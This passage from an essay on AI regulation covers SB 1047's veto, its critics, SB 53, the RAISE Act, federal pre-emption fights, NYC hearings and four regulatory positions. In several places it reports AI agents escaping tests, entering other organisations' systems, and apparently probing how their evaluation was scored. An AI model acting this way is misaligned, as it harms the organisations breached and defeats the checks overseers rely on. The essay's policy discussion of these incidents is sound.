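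If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30% for a later violation. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million, in addition to any damages.

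### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to the bill's use of compute and cost to decide which models to regulate. He did not argue that the models were weak. He wrote that AI's capabilities were growing "at an impressive pace" and that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. In his view, the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, without considering whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, or more so, and that the bill could therefore give the public a false sense of security.

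The warning about small models has some support, since a Qwen model outscored a much larger Llama model in the study for the European Commission. But that is a reason to cover more models. The point about basic functions is weaker, because a developer can't know how every customer will use a general model. The same chatbot might sort one customer's e-mails and help another plan a break-in, and a rule based only on the first use wouldn't cover the second.

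thezvi, a supporter of the bill, replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the required safeguards were mostly to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. This fairly describes the safety protocol but understates the full bill, which also required yearly audits and banned some releases.

### Objections that would apply to a powerful model too

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, argued that the law should govern applications rather than the underlying technology. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. On this view, the maker of the motor can't guarantee that every machine containing it will be safe, so the legal duties should fall on whoever builds the machine.

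Placing duties on whoever applies a model works well for a hospital that uses one to advise on drug doses, because the hospital knows the purpose and a regulator can inspect it. It works less well for cyberattacks, because the person applying the model is the attacker, who will ignore any duties. Only the developer could have tested the model and added safeguards beforehand.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, was more concerned about open research. She argued that the bill would discourage companies from publishing their models' weights, on which many academics depend, and she objected to the shutdown requirement. The final text limited this requirement to copies that the developer controlled, so a company would not have had to switch off a model on a university's computers. But the duty to take reasonable care also covered "derivatives", including unmodified copies and some fine-tuned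 ones, so a company that published its weights would have remained partly responsible for what strangers did with them. The final amendments therefore did not resolve Li's concern about open release, which doesn't depend on how capable the models are. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced a review of AI's risks and made Li one of its leaders.

### Whether a weak reasoner can do great harm

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did rely on weak capability. He wrote in 2024 that before anyone worried about controlling systems much smarter than people, researchers would need at least the beginnings of a design for one smarter than a house cat. LeCun also had other objections, including the effect on open models, which his employer published. But the argument from weakness has often appeared on its own, and it can be set out in three steps:

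1. Current models do not really reason.
2. A system that does not reason cannot cause a catastrophe.
3. Therefore legal duties to prevent catastrophes are premature.

LeCun's claim that models are far from human-level intelligence is more modest than the first premise, which is now hard to defend without qualification because models have proved theorems that nobody had proved before. A critic could define reasoning strictly enough that these models still lack it, perhaps because they fail on long tasks or altered riddles. But under that definition a system can do very difficult things without reasoning, which makes the second premise much less convincing.

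The second premise was doubtful anyway. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through company networks and did damage that the White House put at about $10 billion, without doing any reasoning itself. The people who wrote it supplied the reasoning, and people can do the same for an AI system. The relevant measure is how much the model adds to what an attacker could do without it, which is why the bill covered harms that a model "materially enabled" and left out information available elsewhere. The model doesn't have to be reliable to help an attacker, as the calculations about repeated attacks showed.

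A better version of the premise is that a system that makes frequent mistakes cannot carry out a long attack alone. This was a reasonable description of the models of 2024. No model completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack until Claude Mythos Preview did in 2026.

But even if both premises had been true in 2024, opponents could show that the bill's duties were premature only by forecasting that models would still be harmless when the duties took effect. The audits would have started in 2026, and the bill's threshold was above what developers had reported for the models on sale in 2024. What models couldn't do in 2024 only weakly supports such a forecast, because models went from failing most olympiad proofs to earning gold-medal scores within months.

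One can still argue for waiting, because rules written later can draw on better evidence. The strength of that argument depends on what the early rules would cost. Suppose the duties added $2 million to the cost of a $100 million model. They would be worth it if they lowered the chance of a $500 million disaster by at least 0.4 percentage points (2/500). If they also led companies to stop publishing their weights, as Li feared, the harm from the rules would be much greater and harder to estimate. A critic making this calculation has to estimate the chance of a disaster, which can't be worked out from the claim that models don't reason.

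### How far the duties depended on danger

Supporters answered critics who called the bill premature by saying that its duties would apply only if a model turned out to be dangerous. If models stayed weak, they argued, developers would have little to do.

This is only partly true of the bill that reached Newsom. It would have banned releasing a model only if the risk was unreasonable, and what counted as reasonable care would have varied with the model. But the requirements for a safety protocol, a shutdown capability and audits would have applied to every covered model, including one that had passed every test. The reply better fits an earlier draft, which would have let a developer determine whether its model qualified for a "limited duty exemption", according to the legislative database LegiPlex.

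The bill has to require the protocol and the assessment before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous, since otherwise nobody would have to test it. The yearly audit is harder to defend for a model that has already proved harmless, and the legislature could have kept an exemption for such models.

The incident-reporting rule would have applied regardless of how well a model reasoned. Reportable incidents included a covered model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 caused no known critical harm, but OpenAI would probably have had to report it within 72 hours if the bill had been law and the agents' model was large enough to be covered.

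### David Sacks and the missing take-off

David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a related argument in August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, which many users found disappointing. He wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", as reported in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

In the longer text in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), Sacks acknowledged "strong improvement" in the leading models. He thought the predicted "rapid take-off", in which one model improves itself so quickly that no competitor can catch up, had not happened. In his view, the leading models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking each other, and models were becoming specialised, though he added that this could change.

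He came closer to arguing that models are too weak to regulate when he wrote that they were "still at zero" at setting their own objectives. People had to prompt them heavily, check their output and repeat the process. He concluded that predictions of mass job losses were as overhyped as AGI.

His observation about competition has held up fairly well. The lead on Artificial Analysis' factual test has kept changing hands, and no company seems to have left the others behind. This should reassure people who fear that one company will control everything, but it doesn't address misuse, because an attacker has more models to choose from if several companies have ones that can break into a network.

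Sacks's comments on what models could do have held up less well. Within a year, METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the strongest models reliably, and at the doubling rate AISI calculated, the 80% time horizon grows roughly sevenfold in a year. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had apparently decided on their own to find out how their test was scored, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that models are "at zero" at setting goals. But people gave them their overall task, and Sacks's advice to check a model's output remains sound for most work.

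No take-off had happened by August 2025, so forecasts that one would have were wrong. The lack of one by then was weak evidence about later years, and none of the harms in SB 1047 required a take-off.

### What became law in the states

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, also written by Wiener. It relies more on disclosure than SB 1047 did. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, became very similar to SB 53 after she negotiated amendments.

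| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Money threshold | Training cost above $100 million | Yearly revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
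| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releases with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Highest civil penalty | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Takes effect | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, SB 315.

Newsom objected to SB 1047's compute threshold, but he later signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ figure and gives no more weight to where a model is used. The two bills differ more in the duties they impose. SB 53 lets a developer release a model that it considers risky, as long as it follows its published framework and makes the required disclosures. A $1 million penalty would also do little to deter a company with billions in revenue, so these laws depend heavily on publicity and on the information that regulators receive.

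### Washington and the fight over state laws

Congress had passed no comparable law by December 2026. Much of the federal debate has been about whether federal law should override state law (pre-emption). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also withheld some broadband funds from states whose laws his administration considered "onerous".

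An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the main federal attempts to override state laws in the past year was a statute. Political pressure has been more effective. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House called a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports "unfixable" in February 2026, and that the bill died in the state senate. The Justice Department has since merged its task force into a new one with a broader role, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new task force also coordinates the department's civil lawsuits about AI.

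The administration has not defended this policy by calling AI weak. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed what they called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows.

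The accord has four layers. Companies monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and try to stop the models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and a committee of the company's board oversees the process. The accord revives SB 1047's independent audit without its legal force. The bill would have had a state agency set binding audit rules, whereas the accord names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards together.

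Bills in Congress go further. In July 2026 members of both parties, citing the attack on Hugging Face, proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it judged capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its requirements include independent audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks, and they vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

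As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. An earlier House draft had proposed pre-empting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. In November the Democrats won majorities in both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help to build their successors, the process behind the take-off that Sacks dismissed.

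At a debate in Washington on 1 December, a Utah legislator, a technology lobbyist and a privacy advocate agreed that AI needs more oversight (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The lobbyist, Matt Schruers, argued that conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small companies. Doug Fiefia, the Republican legislator who wrote the Utah bill, replied that states must be able to respond to new risks, and that three years is "a lifetime in AI".

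Under Trahan's approach, if the federal deadline for reporting an incident were one week, New York's 72-hour deadline would stand and California's usual 15-day deadline would give way. But a state law can be stricter than the federal one on deadlines and weaker on audits, so Congress would have to decide whether courts should compare such laws clause by clause or as a whole. Companies would also still face different rules in different states.

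## Four regulatory proposals drawn from the same evidence

Cities have begun to write AI rules too. On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council held a hearing on several bills. One would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay, and others would require companies to disclose information about their AI tools, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* describes another that would let people harmed by AI sue developers in some circumstances and require outside validation before some systems are deployed in the city.

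The witnesses made different proposals. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, asked for a slowdown because he thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI. Gary Marcus called for a pause. A lawyer from the privacy group EPIC (2026) urged the council to address harms that already affect New Yorkers. Two researchers at Princeton have argued elsewhere that governments should mostly avoid extraordinary restrictions and prepare society to withstand damage from AI.

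### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. A new capability has little economic effect until companies have built products around it, reorganised their work and satisfied regulators. Unreliability slows adoption, especially where mistakes are dangerous. For example, a hospital can't let a model write prescriptions if it is right only seven times in ten.

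They conclude that governments have time to regulate AI where people use it, as they do with other technologies. They also want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) similarly recommends rules aimed at use cases and impact, but notes that generative AI's supply chains differ from those existing rules were written for. The company that deploys a chatbot often didn't train the model and may not know how it fails.

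Slow adoption offers no protection against criminals, because an attacker doesn't need to reorganise a company before using a new model. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability and on how much resilience society can build. An attacker who can retry needs only one success, so the evidence of unreliable agents supports their economic forecast much better than their view of security.

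In the same essay, the two researchers call a government intervention "extraordinary" if it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect but haven't yet seen, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. New York's validation requirement would have the first feature and, where the danger is misuse by someone else, the second. It would not have the third, because an elected council would have to pass it.

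Kapoor and Narayanan think bans on releasing models would be costly and ineffective. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have required treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Those efforts worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that adversaries can match the leading models within months.

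The journalist Derek Thompson, whose criticism prompted the essay, accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but not their view of risk. He argues that AI models develop dangerous abilities that even their developers don't foresee, so a government may have to stop companies from selling some models. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that resilience doesn't depend on a single barrier that a competitor can get around.

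A delay of a few months can still help defenders. Suppose a new model can exploit a flaw in many companies' software, and each week defenders repair 10% of the computers still vulnerable. After a four-week head start, 66% of the computers would remain exposed (0.9⁴), but after 26 weeks only about 6% would. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a mild version of this argument. They say voluntary testing before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare, and they rank it low on their scale of extraordinary measures. They disagree with Thompson largely about whether the government should be able to turn such a delay into a ban.

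Their position would be much weaker if attackers kept gaining more than defenders even where the defenders had the same models first. Rising losses at well-protected companies would be evidence of this, but a single break-in would not, since even good defences sometimes fail. Biology may be a harder test than software, because vaccines take much longer to distribute than software updates.

### Marcus's case for stricter control

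Some opponents of SB 1047 treated the weakness of models as a reason not to regulate them, but Marcus treats it as a reason to do so. In May 2023 he told a US Senate panel that AI combined corporate irresponsibility, widespread deployment, a lack of adequate regulation and "inherent unreliability", as The Nation Thailand's *We are facing a perfect storm* (2023) reported. At the same hearing he proposed a safety review before any widespread release, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines.

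In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus rejects the idea that AI must be either "fake" or "dangerous". He writes that sceptics tend to document risks and criticise people such as Yann LeCun for playing those risks down. He also distinguishes a model that has learned to handle a published example from one that has overcome the general weakness behind it.

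In October 2025 Marcus compared AI with air travel, saying that most people would choose not to fly with an airline that wanted deregulation so that it could innovate (Zuckerman (2025), in *Govern or Be Governed*). Passengers can't inspect an aircraft, so someone else has to do it before take-off. The comparison works well for a model with a defined job, such as calculating drug doses, because a regulator can decide what error rate is acceptable. It works less well for a general chatbot, since nobody can list everything it will be used for.

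His demand for a pause goes further than this comparison supports. If the problem is that models make mistakes, stopping the training of new ones would leave the existing models in use in hospitals and law offices. It might even prolong their errors, because newer models have generally done better on factual tests. Restrictions on use would better fit a concern about mistakes.

A supporter of the pause could reply that companies are giving these systems more autonomy before anyone knows how to control them. The attack on Hugging Face supports this reply, but it depends on the systems being capable as well as unreliable. In the same October 2025 talk, Marcus said the gains from ever larger models seemed to be petering out. The research proofs and puzzle scores of 2026 make that look premature. If he had been right, a pause would have prevented much less.

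In a September 2026 post, *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus rejected liability as a substitute for regulation. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues similarly in the Yale Journal on Regulation that liability after the fact, alone, is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". Society depends heavily on AI developers to discover the risks of their own models. But a developer that investigates thoroughly may produce documents that a plaintiff later uses to show it knew of a danger, so fear of lawsuits could discourage it from looking.

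The usual legal standard reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. DT Next's editorial *Product liability* explains that companies are generally liable for dangers they knew or should have known about. A court can therefore penalise a developer for failing to investigate, but only if the plaintiff can show what a competent investigation would have found. The editorial suggests that legislatures could instead apply strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm its product causes even if it couldn't have known of the danger. A tiger's owner is liable on this basis if it bites a neighbour, however well he trained it, and lawmakers once applied the same rule to aircraft. Developers could then no longer use ignorance as a defence, though a company still couldn't pay for a disaster that cost more than it owned.

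Others have more confidence in the courts. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that liability is the most suitable tool for many of AI's risks. It responds to the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who wants a federal moratorium to stop states from creating conflicting liability rules and doubts that judges and state governments have the expertise to apply such rules consistently. The dispute is about which institution copes better with limited knowledge, given that a regulator has to judge in advance how a model will fail, while a court can examine a failure after it happens.

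Independent tests could weaken Marcus's premise by showing that models succeed on unfamiliar tasks as consistently as unattended work requires. One good score wouldn't be enough, given his point about examples and general weaknesses. Strong results across many new tasks would remove unreliability as a reason for control. But they could strengthen Coxon's case, because a dependable model is more useful to an attacker and may be harder to stop if it pursues the wrong goal.

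### Present harms and the power of companies

In 2023, a proposed pause in AI training divided people who agreed about the weaknesses of LLMs. That March, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Marcus signed the letter, which cited the "stochastic parrots" paper as evidence of risk. Bender, Gebru and the paper's two other listed authors objected in a public statement.

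They argued that the letter's concern with powerful future minds drew attention away from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. In their view, harm from AI results from the decisions of the people and companies that build and deploy it. They wanted developers to disclose their training data and model designs, make synthetic media recognisable and answer for what their products generate. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna continued this criticism in their book *The AI Con* (2025), which treats both promises of superhuman AI and warnings about it as hype.

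Like the court rulings on invented citations, this position doesn't depend on whether an LLM understands anything. The company that released the model is responsible either way. The editorial on product liability reaches the same conclusion from the opposite concern. It objects when developers describe their agents as having minds of their own, because such language suggests that nobody at the company is to blame for a break-in.

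Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, by a legal scholar, shows what a law organised around harm might cover. It starts with interests the law already protects: privacy, autonomy, equality and safety. It then asks which duties companies need in order to respect them, whatever the technology. One of its cases is the lawsuit of Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after using a Character.AI chatbot heavily. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle the suit in January 2026. The article also includes the attack on Hugging Face as a case, so a harm-centred law could address security too.

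But such a law may react too late. Legislators can learn from many small cases of discrimination, but they might get no small warning before a pandemic started with a model's help. A defender of the statement could answer that public attention is limited and companies have reason to prefer talking about hypothetical disasters. This answer was strong in 2023, when most of the feared events were still hypothetical. It is weaker now that companies' own agents have entered other organisations' systems and some of the gravest warnings come from people who have left those companies.

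In *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, Herbosch (2026) uses examples from discrimination and liability law to argue against dividing regulation into rules for today's AI and rules for tomorrow's. The division is often unnecessary. If a company must record what its agents do, the same record could help a customer who received the wrong refund and an investigator who wants to know how an agent escaped from a test. Some rules, however, would not help both, such as a limit on training compute, which would not help the customer.

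The best evidence against a law based only on present harms would be a disaster that came without any earlier complaints to warn of it, but that a test before release would have predicted. Even then, the critics' argument about power would still apply. If the leading companies choose the tests, set the pace of development and decide when to resume it, a safety policy could strengthen the companies it is supposed to restrain.

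### Precaution and the calls for a slower pace

Bengio and colleagues describe the problem behind the fourth proposal as an "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while good evidence about its risks accumulates slowly. Governments that act early may be stuck with measures that don't work, but those that wait for conclusive evidence may act only after harm has occurred. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* doesn't recommend particular policies, so someone who accepts the dilemma still has to decide whether acting too early or too late would be worse.

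*Radical Optionality* argues that governments should make strong efforts to keep their options open. It warns that delay has risks, even though delay is tempting when reasonable experts disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, what form it will take and which rules will suit it. LawAI, which presents the essay on its website, calls the case for such efforts "overwhelmingly strong" for anyone who believes that transformative AI is possible.

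The mere possibility of a catastrophe can justify modest measures, such as hiring experts and requiring companies to report incidents, because these would be useful under almost any forecast. A long halt to training has much larger drawbacks and needs a stronger reason. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI seemed to deny this at the New York hearing. When the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked how large the risk of a catastrophe was, Dwyer said she didn't know and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

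For most decisions, the probability matters. A $50 billion pause that removed the whole risk of a $1 trillion disaster would be worth its cost if the risk were 20% (an expected loss of $200 billion) but not if it were 1% ($10 billion). Dwyer's answer makes more sense for human extinction, which no benefit could offset. She also proposed that companies should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that it will stay under human control. This standard puts the burden of proof on the developer but doesn't specify who decides whether the case is strong enough.

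Industry leaders began to support a slower pace shortly before the hearing. Days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed that development should slow, KSAT reports. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed outside evaluators who would work inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

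Coordination is the hardest part because a company that stops alone may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't. Each company therefore has a reason to continue, even if all of them would prefer to slow down. A binding rule could remove that reason, but only within the territory it covers. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that executives have called for a global standards body led by the United States, and that Washington has dismissed the idea. The council was also considering a "kill switch" for rogue systems, which Coxon thought might help in the short term but wouldn't be enough to ensure safety in the long run.

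Critics can object that if uncertainty alone were enough, it would justify almost any restriction. Kapoor and Narayanan would ask for clear evidence of harm, or at least for proof that milder measures can't work. The best reply is to match each restriction to the evidence and make it easy to reverse, for example with a pause that ends once outside testers confirm that a specific safeguard works. Since the break-ins of 2026, critics can no longer say that agents escaping from tests is only a predicted harm, though they can still say so of extinction.

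Two kinds of evidence could weaken the precautionary case. Developers might show, over several generations of models, that they can predict dangerous abilities before release and keep agents within their limits. Evidence might also show that a slowdown moves the most advanced work to companies and countries that test less, which would count against a pause even if the danger is as great as Coxon fears.

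### Measures that different premises can support

| Proposal | View of the models | Main demand | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | Useful, but slow to spread through the economy | Resilience and rules for particular uses | Attackers gain more than well-equipped defenders |
| Marcus | Too unreliable to trust in new situations | Review before release, a pause, and liability as an addition | Consistent success on unfamiliar tasks |
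| Present harms | Products whose makers are responsible for them | Disclosure and accountability for companies | A disaster that only testing in advance could have prevented |
| Precaution | Possibly very dangerous, with large uncertainty | Early measures and a slower frontier | Proven control, or a slowdown that moves the work elsewhere |

People can also support the same policy for opposite reasons. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls Kapoor and Narayanan's view of AI "deeply wrong" but accepts that their policy conclusions may be right. It argues that because AI is not normal, the West must not slow its defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

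Incident reporting fits all four positions, although not everyone who holds them has endorsed a particular law. It would show Kapoor and Narayanan which defences need money, give Marcus a record of failures outside the laboratory, and help injured people find out what happened to them. It could also give those who favour precaution an early warning.

Existing reporting duties may miss important cases. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the EU's reporting rule has key limitations, and that regulators must interpret it in light of its purpose for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face to be reported. It mentions two other incidents that came to light later, one in May 2026 involving RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The four positions would differ again on the definition of an incident.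 A law that counts only catastrophes and near misses would help Coxon, but it would not record a screening tool repeatedly rejecting qualified applicants.

Independent testing also has broad support. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the agents had copied existing software. The researchers wanted academics, non-profits and governments to carry out such tests. Marcus would have reason to welcome this, and it fits the 2023 statement's call for more disclosure.

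The proposals differ in what happens after a bad result. If a tester can only publish a report, the company and its customers decide what to do. Under New York's proposal, failing validation could keep a system out of the city, and a review like the one for medicines could keep it off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria would require much more evidence to justify that kind of review than to justify publishing a report.

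On liability, the four positions differ mainly over who should pay. If a hospital ignores a model's known error rate, most of them could support making the hospital pay at least part of the cost. If a criminal uses an openly published model to rob a bank, the statement and the strict liability position would hold the developer responsible as well. Kapoor and Narayanan's second criterion, which concerns burdens on people who didn't directly cause the harm, seems to favor holding only the criminal responsible. A legislature that promises "clear liability" would have to choose between these answers.
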